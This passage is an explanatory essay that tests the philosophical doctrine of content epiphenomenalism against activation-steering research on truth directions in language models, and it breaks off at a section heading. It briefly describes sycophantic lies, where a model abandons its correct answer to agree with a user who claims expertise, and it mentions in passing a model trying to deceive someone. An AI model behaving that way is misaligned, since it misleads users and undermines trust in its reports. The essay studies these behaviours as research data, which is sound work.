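# Content epiphenomenalism and activation steering: do a language model's beliefs cause behavior through what they mean?

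## What does it mean for a belief to cause behavior through its content?

Content epiphenomenalism is the view that mental states such as beliefs cause behavior, but never because of what they are about. Philosophers developed the arguments for and against it with humans in mind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide a new kind of case because an experimenter can read and overwrite any number inside a running model. In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen list of numbers to the model's internal state partway through a computation, which changes what the model writes. Some of these lists seem to correspond to something a person could put into words, for instance that a sentence is true. When adding one changes the output, the altered state may cause the change through what it means, or the numbers may cause it without the meaning making any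 difference.

### Beliefs, contents and vehicles

Ana looks at a dark sky and takes an umbrella to work. The everyday explanation is that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires is called folk psychology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, most philosophers accept that beliefs and desires exist and are central to folk psychology, though some doubt their existence.

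Believing and wanting are propositional attitudes, states that relate a thinker to a content. The content is what the state represents, and it can be true or false. The content of Ana's belief is that it will rain. A farmer in a drought may hope that it will rain, and a bride may fear that it will, so one content can lead to very different behavior depending on the attitude. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the same holds for machines, since a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has the war as its goal. Knowing which concepts are active is also not enough to identify the content, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

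Ana's belief presumably exists as a pattern of activity in her brain. That pattern is the vehicle, the physical or computational item that carries the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle, and the content is the territory they represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for AI researchers, uses this distinction to clarify the word "feature", which researchers use both for something inside a network and for what the network detects, such as a dog's head or a curved edge. In a neural network, the candidate vehicles include the activity of single units and directions in the space of possible activity.

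### Two questions about a cause

Even if Ana's belief caused her to take the umbrella, we can still ask which of the belief's properties made the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates this question with a person who slips on a yellow banana peel and falls. A slippery peel of any other color would also have made the person fall. The peel's slipperiness is therefore causally relevant to the fall, meaning that the peel caused the fall because it was slippery. Relevance also depends on which aspect of the effect we want to explain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), a square paperweight dropped into soft clay leaves a dent. The paperweight's shape explains the shape of the dent and its mass explains the depth, while its color explains neither.

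The most important example here comes from a 1988 book by the philosopher Fred Dretske, which the essay *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes. A soprano sings a plea on a high note and a glass shatters. Her words have a meaning, but it has nothing to do with why the glass broke. The glass would have shattered anyway if she had sung nonsense syllables at the same pitch and volume, and it would probably have survived if she had murmured the same plea an octave lower. The meaning may well be relevant, though, to what a sympathetic listener does next.

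The soprano case relies on varying one property while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the effect changes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry turns this comparison into three conditions that a relevant property has to meet: without the property the effect would not have occurred, with it the effect would have occurred, and no accompanying property is what actually produces the effect. The last condition is needed for cases like a fire that gives off both heat and smoke and melts nearby wax. Ordinarily, if there had been no smoke, there would have been no fire and the wax would have stayed solid, but the smoke does not melt the wax.

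Ana's belief seems different from the soprano's plea because what it is about seems to matter to her behavior. In an example from PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation*, a person puts a bucket of water over a fire because they believe the water is frozen. They would have no reason to do so if they believed it was steaming hot. *Mental Causation*, an encyclopedia entry, describes a man who decides not to enter a room because he believes there is a snake in it. Content also appears in explanations of behavior that nobody chooses, as when another man in the entry starts to quiver because he fears there is a snake in the room.

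A soprano can easily keep the same pitch and change the words, but it is hard to run the same comparison on a believer, because changing what someone believes also changes their brain. Suppose Ana comes to believe that the day will be dry and leaves her umbrella at home. Her behavior fits the idea that the content of her belief made the difference. It fits equally well with the idea that the brain pattern caused the behavior and the content was a by-product that had no effect on it.

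### Content epiphenomenalism and the older doctrine

The word "epiphenomenalism" originally meant the broader claim that mental events have no effects at all. On this view, a brain event causes both a feeling and the next brain event, and the feeling causes nothing. Thomas Huxley, who held this view in 1874, compared mental events to a steam whistle that contributes nothing to the work of the locomotive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) recounts. William James, who rejected it, compared them to a traveler's shadow, which has no influence on the traveler's steps.

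Hardly anyone now holds this view about the whole mind. One reason is that reasoning looks like a causal process, so a philosopher who accepted the view could not consistently claim to have reasoned their way to it. A more direct reason is that most philosophers of mind think each mental event is a physical event. If Ana's belief is a brain state, it has effects, because brain states move muscles.

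That reply does not show that a belief's content causes anything. C. D. Broad's 1925 definition of epiphenomenalism, which *Mental Causation* quotes, covers both the claim that mental events cause nothing and the claim that they cause things only "in virtue of their physiological characteristics". Content epiphenomenalism makes the second claim about content. A content epiphenomenalist can agree that Ana's belief caused her to go to the umbrella stand, and even that the painfulness of pain makes people wince. But they deny that the belief's being about rain contributed anything, any more than the meaning of the soprano's words helped to break the glass.

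Dretske thought this conclusion intolerable, but stated the worry behind it clearly. In a 1990 passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, he wrote that events with meanings may have plenty of physical effects, yet the fact that they have those meanings "won't help explain why they do what they do". Some philosophers accept the conclusion. McGinn argues in *Epiphenomenal Facts* that whether a belief counts as knowledge depends partly on whether it is true, and that truth makes no difference to what the belief causes. Ana takes the umbrella whether or not it later rains. McGinn holds that content is in much the same position, because it too depends on things outside the believer. The point about truth is convincing, but extending it to content needs more argument, since Ana would still take the umbrella if her belief were false, but probably not if she believed something else.

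Other arguments for the view start from the premise that computation responds only to form, or from the exclusion argument, which holds that a distinct mental property can't contribute to an effect that already has a complete physical cause. Defenders of content have to show more than that beliefs have effects. Jerry Fodor required that the causal relations among attitudes match the relations among their contents, as when believing p and "if p then q" causes believing q.

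### How a language model turns text into activations

A language model computes which piece of text is likely to come next. A program first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position, partly by mixing in numbers from earlier positions and partly by doing arithmetic on the list itself. In "Paris is in France", the list at "France" comes to depend on "Paris". After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

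An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and position. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Activations change with every input, while the weights, the numbers that the layers use in their calculations, stay fixed after training. Chalmers connects this difference to the distinction between standing beliefs and active judgments. Ana believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and a network would encode a standing belief like this in its weights. It would encode a currently active judgment in its activations, which steering changes.

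People dispute whether language models have beliefs, since many think that only a thing with a mind can have them. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader category, "generalized propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat might have, since it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. If a language model has a state like this that represents Paris as being in France, we can ask whether that content affects the output even if we don't know whether the model has a mind.

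### Probes, truth directions and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021), whose work Chalmers discusses, studied a network trained on descriptions of a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest". They trained probes to recover from the network's activations which propositions were true in that world. When a probe succeeds with a linear rule, true and false statements lie on different sides of a boundary in the space of activations. A direction along which they separate is called a truth direction.

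The simplest way to find one is to run the model on many true statements and many false ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract the false group's average from the true group's. This is called taking a difference of means. The example below uses made-up activations of only two numbers each.

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 1) |
| Oslo is in Norway | true | (4, 3) |
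| Lima is in Peru | true | (5, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (0, 3) |
| Oslo is in Kenya | false | (1, 5) |
| Lima is in Egypt | false | (2, 4) |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones average (1, 4), so the direction is v = (4, 2) − (1, 4) = (3, −2). This direction also gives a probe, which multiplies the first number of an activation by 3 and the second by −2, adds the results, and subtracts 1.5 to put the boundary halfway between the two averages. All three true statements score above zero, and all three false ones score below zero.

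Steering uses the same vector to change an activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the direction, α sets the strength of the push, and h′ is the activation passed to the next layer in place of h. Suppose that "Rome is in Brazil" produces h = (1, 3). The probe gives it −4.5, which is on the false side. With α = 1, the new activation is (1, 3) + (3, −2) = (4, 1), and the probe gives 8.5, which is on the true side. With α = 0.25, the new activation is (1.75, 2.5), and the probe gives −1.25, which is still on the false side. A negative α pushes the activation toward the false side.

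Suppose the model has to answer "true" or "false", and its remaining layers simply make the score for "true" exceed the score for "false" by the first number minus the second. Before steering, the difference is −2, which the standard conversion turns into a probability of about 12 percent for "true". After steering with α = 1, the difference is 3, and the probability is about 95 percent. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and their layers after the point of intervention don't follow such a simple rule, but steering them is the same addition.

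A successful probe does not guarantee that steering will work. Each activation could have a third number, 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, that the later layers do not use. A probe that read only this number would classify every statement correctly, but adding to the number would not change the model's output. Researchers therefore often follow a probe with an intervention. Chalmers describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) did this with a network trained on the board game Othello. They first used probes to find how its activations encoded the pieces on the board. They then altered an activation that corresponded to a black piece on a given square so that it corresponded to a white one. After this change, the network's moves suited the altered board better than the real one. Chalmers takes this as stronger evidence than a probe alone that the network has a state with the position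 of the pieces as its content.

### What is at stake

Steering changed the model's answer about Rome from "false" to "true". We can describe this change in terms of content, as the model coming to represent the statement as true and answering accordingly. We can also describe it in terms of position, as an activation moving from (1, 3) to (4, 1), into a region whose points the later layers turn into "true". Someone who had never heard of Rome or Brazil could predict the output from the second description. So the added vector changes the output, but it may do so because of what the resulting state means, or only because of where that state lies. Successful steering doesn't show which, because the vector changes the position and, if the state has any content, presumably the content too. Ana's change of mind raised the same problem, but with a model, a researcher can choose the exact change,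 compare it with other changes of the same size, and follow its effects on related statements.

The answer matters a great deal to people who take folk psychology at face value. Dretske said that if beliefs and desires were not causally relevant to behavior, it was hard to see why they would be worth having. The answer also matters for moral responsibility, because it is hard to hold people responsible for what their bodies do if their deliberations and decisions play no part in it. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* offers defenders of folk psychology a way to make the answer matter less. In its example, a man is leaving to visit a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. The paper argues that the visit helps to explain why he posted the letter but did not cause him to post it in Dretske's sense, so reasons can make an action intelligible without being causally relevant to it.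 The example is shaky, since by the paper's own account his wife would not have asked if he had not been leaving. But if the general idea is right, talk of beliefs could survive the discovery that content is causally irrelevant to behavior.

The question also matters to eliminativists, who hold that there are no beliefs or desires of the kind folk psychology describes. The best known, Patricia and Paul Churchland, treat folk psychology as a causal theory and argue that a better one may replace it and discard its crude categories of belief and desire. A language model comes close to the situation they have in mind, because arithmetic gives a complete account of each output without any reference to belief. If content turned out to add nothing to that account, eliminativists would have a worked example of their view. But if researchers could not predict the effects of steering across many different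 sentences without referring to what the states represent, eliminativists would have to explain why such a crude theory was so hard to replace.

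## What happens when a truth direction is added to a model's activations?

The numbers for "Rome is in Brazil" were invented, but researchers have done this to real models. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found truth directions in LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. They got two of the models to label false statements as true by adding these directions. Later researchers have asked what conditions a result like this must meet before it counts as evidence of a belief. They have also found a direction that separates right from wrong very well but has no useful effect when added.

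### Where Marks and Tegmark intervened

Marks and Tegmark wrote thousands of short statements from templates. Some placed a city in a country ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), some translated a Spanish word, and some compared two numbers. They kept to facts that the models had very probably learned, so that gaps in the models' knowledge would not affect the results.

They first used patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to find which activations affect the model's verdict on a statement. One prompt gave two statements with correct labels, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt changed only "Chicago" to "Toronto", which made the statement true. They reran the Chicago prompt with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Toronto prompt, and measured how far the model moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".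 They repeated this for each layer and position.

Swapping activations over the city's name had a large effect, probably because they encode which city the statement is about. So did swapping activations at the end of the prompt, where the model has already computed its answer. Swapping activations over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it also had an effect. A full stop is the same whichever city comes before it, so the activation there must contain information from earlier in the statement. Marks and Tegmark guessed that this information included whether the statement was true.

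They therefore took their directions from this region, which in the 13-billion-parameter model was the full stop at layer 15. Each direction was the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones, scaled so that adding it once would move the average false statement to the average true one. They then tested the directions on different subjects. For example, they added a direction found with statements about cities to the activations over statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and the model had to continue with "TRUE" or "FALSE".

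### How far false statements came to look true

Marks and Tegmark reported a normalized indirect effect, which is the share of the gap between false and true statements that the push closes. For false statements, the formula is

effect = (steered false − unsteered false) / (unsteered true − unsteered false)

Each term is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Suppose this average is −0.5 for false statements and 0.5 for true ones, and the push raises the average for false statements to 0.35. The effect is then 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. For true statements pushed toward false, the calculation is the same with true and false swapped.

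| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
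| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The best direction for the 13-billion-weight model closed 85 percent of the gap for false statements and 97 percent for true ones. One figure for the 70-billion-weight model is above 1, so after the push the model rated true statements as false more strongly, on average, than it rates actual false statements. These scores are large, but they average probabilities, so they don't show how many individual answers flipped. With the symmetrical numbers in the example, a push that only damaged the model and made it equally likely to answer true or false would score 0.5, so damage doesn't easily explain scores around 0.9. The 0.53 in the fourth row is less impressive because it is close to 0.5.

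The two rows for cities alone show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the effect of adding its direction. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, produced probes that classified the Spanish statements about as well as the difference of means did. But in the smaller model, adding the logistic regression direction had only about a fifth of the effect of adding the difference-of-means direction. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to the way logistic regression finds the best boundary between true and false statements. If some other feature overlaps with truth, that boundary can tilt away from the direction along which the model encodes truth.

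The last row is more troubling. Its direction comes from text that states no facts and ends in either the word the model found most likely or its hundredth choice. This direction has no obvious connection with truth, yet it closed 70 percent of the gap for false statements in the smaller model, probably because true statements are also likely text. Across the Spanish statements, truth and the probability that the larger model assigned to the text had a correlation of 0.95.

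Marks and Tegmark did have statements for which likelihood and truth diverge. When a sentence says that a Spanish word does *not* mean something, the likely ending usually makes it false, and the correlation between likelihood and truth is −0.89. Probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on data of this kind, which is good evidence that the models encode something about truth beyond likelihood. But the steering test used only the Spanish statements without "not", where pushing toward "likely" and pushing toward "true" should have much the same effect. Some truth directions did no better than the likelihood direction, and in the smaller model the one from number comparisons did worse. The direction from statements about cities, with and without "not", did better than the likelihood direction in both models, both at making false statements look true and especially at making true statements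 look false, so likelihood probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Still, the evidence that these models encode truth is stronger than the evidence that truth is what the steering changed. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that with such simple facts they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### Four tests for a belief

Even if the direction tracks truth, the states it picks out may not count as beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a state inside a model can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

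A state is accurate if the statements it marks as true mostly are true, at least on subjects where the model ought to know. Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy as a criterion because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and if they don't, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. Accuracy can mislead because researchers can check it only on settled facts, which are also widely accepted and easy to look up. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to detect truth. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included sentences with "not".

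Coherence requires a model to mark related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give the same mark to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing the facts, just as they can know that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd without counting them. But many things besides belief are also coherent. For example, the sentences that are true in an imaginary world fit together as well as the ones that are true in ours.

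Uniformity means that one way of reading a model's internal state works for every subject, including cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for researchers' benefit, because a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that nobody could easily read. They count some of Marks and Tegmark's results as weak evidence against uniformity. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false "larger than" statements was roughly the opposite of the one for "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of statement shared a direction, so uniformity may increase with model size.

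Steering tests the use criterion, which requires the model to use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, to work out what to output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone tells a model that it is raining, that they want to stay dry, and that they can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the state.

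The umbrella case is imaginary, and it would require much more of a model than Marks and Tegmark's experiment did. To label a statement "TRUE", a model needs only a link from the altered activation to one word. To give up the umbrella for the newspaper, it has to combine the altered state with the rain, the wish to stay dry and what it knows about newspapers. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why researchers have no general test of this kind. If an experimenter changes a plural noun to a singular one inside a model, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". The expected effect of a changed belief depends on the model's goals and other beliefs. For example, a model trying to deceive someone would also do better with true beliefs, but its output would look very different from an honest model's.

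*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the same criteria to states inside language models that correspond to emotions. It concludes that steering these states shows only a weak, "role-neutral" form of use, because the states affect the output but nobody has shown that they do the other things an emotion does. The same conclusion seems fair for Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, since their experiments showed that the altered state has effects but left open whether it has the range of effects a belief would have.

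### Steering whole layers and single attention heads

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers update, which is where Marks and Tegmark intervened. They also trained probes on single attention heads, the units within a layer that bring in information from earlier positions.

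Large models did well on accuracy and showed moderate coherence. They also met the criterion of use, since steering along the probe directions reliably changed their behavior. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that stayed consistent across domains, which is encouraging for uniformity after the mixed results from LLaMA-2. The results for single heads were particularly good, which matters for locating the vehicle of a belief, because a head is a much smaller and more definite part of the model than the whole residual stream.

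Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. On a functionalist account, a state is a belief because of its role, roughly its causes and effects.

A content epiphenomenalist could accept all of this. Accuracy, coherence and uniformity concern the information a state carries, and use, as steering usually tests it, concerns whether the state has effects. A state could carry the information and have the effects without the information explaining them, just as a soprano's plea can shatter a glass without its meaning explaining why the glass breaks. The only part of the four criteria that poses a problem for the epiphenomenalist is the phrase "in a role appropriate for belief", because which role is appropriate depends on what the belief is about.

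### One general direction or many narrow ones

A direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones across many subjects does not necessarily change the model's output when added to its activations. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues distinguished these two properties in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. They also collected sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

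In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all of these at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues argue that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work for all subjects to those that work for only one.

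To isolate domain-specific truth directions, researchers trained a probe on all the data, removed the direction it found from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. Once they had removed the shared directions, they trained a separate probe on each domain. The directions these probes found worked well in their own domain but barely better than chance in the others.

The steering test used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. The researchers paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much more probability the model assigned to the correct one. They added each direction at layer 15 with α = −2. The sign is presumably negative because lies were treated as the positive class, so subtracting the direction pushes the model toward truth.

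On average, the domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Suppose the model had only two answers to choose from and gave the correct one a probability of 90 percent. If the logarithms are natural, a domain-specific direction would raise this to about 90.4 percent, and the general direction would lower it to about 89.4 percent. The effects were larger where the model was already confident and minimal where it favored the wrong answer. The directions that helped did so by making the wrong answer less likely, without changing the probability of the correct one.

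The direction that fit the meaning "true" across the most subjects had a slightly harmful effect, while directions with a much narrower fit helped slightly. This seems to be a problem for the idea that a steered state acts because it means "true". Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones drive the output. If so, "true in general" would be a useful summary for someone interpreting the model, but the model would not use it to produce its output.

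These results also have a more mundane explanation, which may well be right. The general direction had to cover sycophancy as well as facts, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, so the general direction may be a poor guide to what a pure truth direction would do. The task could also explain why the effects are so much smaller than Marks and Tegmark's. Pushing a model toward "true" can determine its answer when it only has to label a statement it has been given, but the push can't help it recall somebody's name, because it contains no information about which name is correct.

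### A direction for being on the right track

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks whether a model's own reasoning is going well. They trained a tiny model, with four layers and 3 million weights, on a puzzle from the television game *Countdown*. The model gets six numbers and has to combine some of them to reach a target. To reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. It writes out each step and can go back to an earlier one if it gets stuck.

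This setup lets researchers measure whether the final answer is right and whether the target is still reachable after each step. If only 3 and 450 are left, for example, no operation yields 425. Probes could predict from early in the reasoning whether the final answer would be right, and by the end they scored about 0.94 on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

Steering did not turn this information into better reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues tried the probes' directions, differences of means, and vectors tuned directly to make correct final answers more likely. They added these at different positions and strengths, and in different parts of the model. In one set of tests on attention heads, with 256 puzzles per test, the best result was five more correct final answers. The difference of means gained five correct answers and lost four, and the tuned vector gained five and lost three. A probe direction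 added to all the heads gained three and lost seven. Steering changed whether the next step kept the target within reach just as rarely, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Steering at many points changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

The model solves about 71 percent of puzzles unaided, which leaves roughly 74 out of 256 that steering could have fixed. A gain of five with a loss of three or four is indistinguishable from noise, although a sample of this size could also miss a small real benefit. The next-step results call for caution for a separate reason, which is that one of the paper's examples of a dead end can be solved. It has 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 left with a target of 425, and a solution exists: 3 × 10 is 30, 50 ÷ 10 is 5, and 450 − (30 − 5) is 425. The mistake may be limited to this example, and the final-answer results don't depend on it.

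The bigger problem is that we shouldn't expect a direction meaning "this is going well" to improve accuracy. A hiker who becomes convinced that she is on the right path is no more likely to be on it, and if she is lost, she will be slower to turn around. Pushing a model toward "this is going well" should likewise make it backtrack less, which could easily lead to more wrong answers. The failure to improve accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the state lacks this content or that the content does nothing. Changes in backtracking would be a better test. Nwadike and colleagues found that steering affected how often the model backtracked, but the effect varied with the method, the position and the part of the model. The tuned vectors' failure to improve accuracy is harder to explain away, because they were tuned only to make correct answers more likely.

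### Changing the attitude or changing the content

Marks and Tegmark's experiments contain two ways of getting a model to answer "TRUE" after "The city of Chicago is in Canada". One is to add the truth direction over the end of the statement. This changes the model's attitude to the statement, which it now treats as true, but the statement is still about Chicago. The other is to replace the activation over "Chicago" with the one for "Toronto", which changes the content. If the swap works completely, the later layers process a statement about Toronto, and "TRUE" is the correct answer. The edit to the Othello network that turned a black piece into a white one also changed the content.

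The answer "TRUE" doesn't show which of these has happened, but a further question might. If the model were asked to name the currency used in Chicago, the truth direction could push it toward Canadian dollars, while the city swap would not.

There is some evidence that models handle a similar distinction with separate mechanisms. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" and studied how they keep the two colors apart. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* describes a "slot" that holds a color and a "router" that selects Anna's belief or reality. When the researchers moved the slot's contents between the two, the answer shifted 87 to 95 percent of the way, depending on the model, as if the slot carried no label for whose color it was. Anna's belief and reality are both things the model represents,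 so this result does not show how the model's own attitudes work. But it suggests that researchers can change what a state represents separately from how the model treats it.

Someone could object that adding the truth direction does change a content. Rejecting the claim that Chicago is in Canada is much the same as accepting that it is not in Canada, so adding the direction may replace one content with its opposite. Or the activation over the full stop may itself mean that the preceding statement is true. Both descriptions are reasonable. On the second, Marks and Tegmark varied a content, but it was the same content whatever the statement was about. Their experiment would then bear on whether the state affects behavior because it means "true" rather than "likely", but the plain Spanish statements are badly suited to deciding that.

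Whichever description we choose, adding a truth direction leaves the subject of the statement unchanged. We learned that the soprano's words were irrelevant to the glass breaking by imagining different words at the same pitch. Adding a truth direction is more like changing the pitch and keeping the words. It can show that accepting a statement has different effects from rejecting it, but it cannot show on its own that those effects depend on whether the statement is about umbrellas or cities.

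To test that, a researcher could keep the push the same and vary the statement. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model is helping someone save money on a record player, which costs $50 at one shop and $75 at another. If a researcher pushes "75 is bigger than 50" toward false, the model should recommend the $75 one as cheaper. The same push on the statement about umbrellas should change what the model recommends in the rain but not which record player it recommends. Marks and Tegmark let the model choose only between "TRUE" and "FALSE", so a successful push had the same effect whatever the statement was about. Some experiments have gone beyond such labels. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), for example, reports that steering a model's belief about its own answer affects whether it takes the answer back.

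## If computation runs on form, how can meaning make a difference?

Suppose the record-player experiment works perfectly, so that the push changes the model's advice about record players but not about umbrellas. Two arguments from the philosophy of mind imply that, even then, the content of the altered state didn't cause the change. One starts from how computers work, and the other from how thoughts get their contents. Philosophers first applied both to people, on the assumption that the brain is a kind of computer. Applying them to a language model doesn't require that assumption, because the model is a computer program.

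### The argument from form

When someone types 2 + 3 into a calculator, its circuits respond to voltages. The voltages stand for numbers, but the circuits would respond in the same way if the voltages stood for nothing. The same is true of a language model's layers and the activations they process. In the example of "Rome is in Brazil", the steered activation, (4, 1), leads to the answer "true" whether it represents something about Rome, something about cheese or nothing.

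Ned Block described the problem this creates for human thought in *Can the mind change the world?* (1990). In a passage quoted by Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, he lists three claims that all seem true but conflict:

1. The content of a thought is causally relevant to the thought's effects.
2. The content of a thought comes down to the meanings of representations inside the thinker.
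3. The processors inside the thinker respond to the "syntactic forms" of these representations and not to their meanings.

The first claim is common sense, the third is a basic assumption of the theory that the mind is a computer, and the second connects them. Figdor extracts an argument against content from the conflict:

1. Internal processors respond to the syntax of representations, not to their meaning.
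2. Only the properties that internal processors respond to have effects.
3. So the meaning of a representation has no effects.

Fodor accepted the first premise, which he called the formality condition. He compared the syntax of a mental symbol to the shape of a key, which determines what locks the key can open. A tag on the key that reads "garage" has no effect on which locks it opens.

Stephen Stich concluded that psychologists should stop referring to content. In his syntactic theory of the mind (quoted in Devitt 1991, *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*), a psychologist maps a person's states to sentence-like objects so that the causal relations among the states mirror the formal relations among the objects. The psychologist can then predict that someone in the states mapped to "p" and "if p then q" will enter the state mapped to "q", without knowing what p is about. Stich can hold this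 view without denying that beliefs exist. He explains in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011) that his official thesis was only that serious scientific psychology should not use the everyday notions of belief and desire.

### What counts as form?

The argument is unclear because "syntax" can mean two things. Devitt distinguishes a symbol's form (its shape or physical arrangement) from its syntax (its role in a system of symbols). A spoken sentence and a written copy of it have the same syntax but very different forms. Whether a word is a noun depends on how it combines with other words, so you can't tell from its physical form alone.

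If the first premise is about physical form, it is plausible, but the argument then rules out too much. It would imply that the roles symbols play have no more effect on behavior than their meanings do, so the properties cited by Stich's psychology would fail to be causes, as would those cited by Fodor's. Adams makes a similar point in *Comparison Shopping in the Philosophy of Mind* against Fodor, who treated content as a much harder problem than functional properties, the properties a state has because of its causal role. Cups, for example, are defined by their function and can be clay or steel, and we don't expect to find laws of nature about cups as such. Adams thinks that causation by functional role is just as mysterious as causation by content.

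If "syntax" in the premise means a role, then the premise already implies that a property can have effects without being a basic physical property. Denying that meaning can have effects too then requires a further reason. Figdor points out that the difference between syntax and meaning isn't reason enough, since both might have whatever feature makes processors respond to a property.

People who say that "only the numbers" cause a language model's output are already describing the model at a level above the physics. Two chips can store the same number in different physical ways, and the number predicts the output on both. If a number can be causally relevant even though the chip responds only to voltages, we can't dismiss content merely because the layers respond only to numbers. Jens Harbecke and Oron Shagrir go further and argue that content can help determine which computation a system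 carries out. It is also unclear what the syntax of an activation would be. Stich doubted that either his own account or Fodor's fits neural networks comfortably, since both rely on states structured like sentences.

The usual reason for explaining behavior by syntax alone is that a symbol's meaning, unlike its syntax, depends partly on things outside the system. The second argument is based on this claim.

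### Twin Earth and the argument from surroundings

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which people there call "water", is XYZ instead of H₂O. Everyone on Earth has a double there. The doubles can share every association with the word, and nobody has to know any chemistry. (The human body is full of water, so the doubles can't be perfect copies, but philosophers usually ignore this.) When a woman on Earth says "Water is wet", she is talking about H₂O, while her double, saying the same words, is talking about XYZ. Many philosophers conclude that the two also have different beliefs, since their beliefs are about different things.

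The view that content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings is called externalism. It creates a problem because causes seem to work through their intrinsic properties, the ones a thing has regardless of its surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a convincing counterfeit dollar that gets someone a soda from a machine. The machine responds to the size and design of the bill. Whether the bill came from the mint or from a garage makes no difference. The argument is then:

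1. A property of a cause is relevant to an effect only if it is intrinsic to the cause.
2. The content of a belief is not intrinsic to it.
3. So the content of a belief is not relevant to any effect.

The woman and her double seem to confirm the conclusion. Each believes there is something called "water" in the glass in front of her, and both reach for it with the same movement. Stich used cases like this to argue that content has no place in scientific psychology. He assumed that psychological explanations should use only properties that supervene on a person's current internal state, which means that any two people in the same internal state must share them. Believing that Eisenhower played golf is not such a property, because the matching belief of Stich's double is about a different statesman in a distant part of the universe.

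The argument from form, if it works, shows that no kind of meaning can affect behavior. The argument from surroundings applies only to broad content, the kind that depends on things outside the thinker, and not to purely internal content.

### Two networks with the same weights

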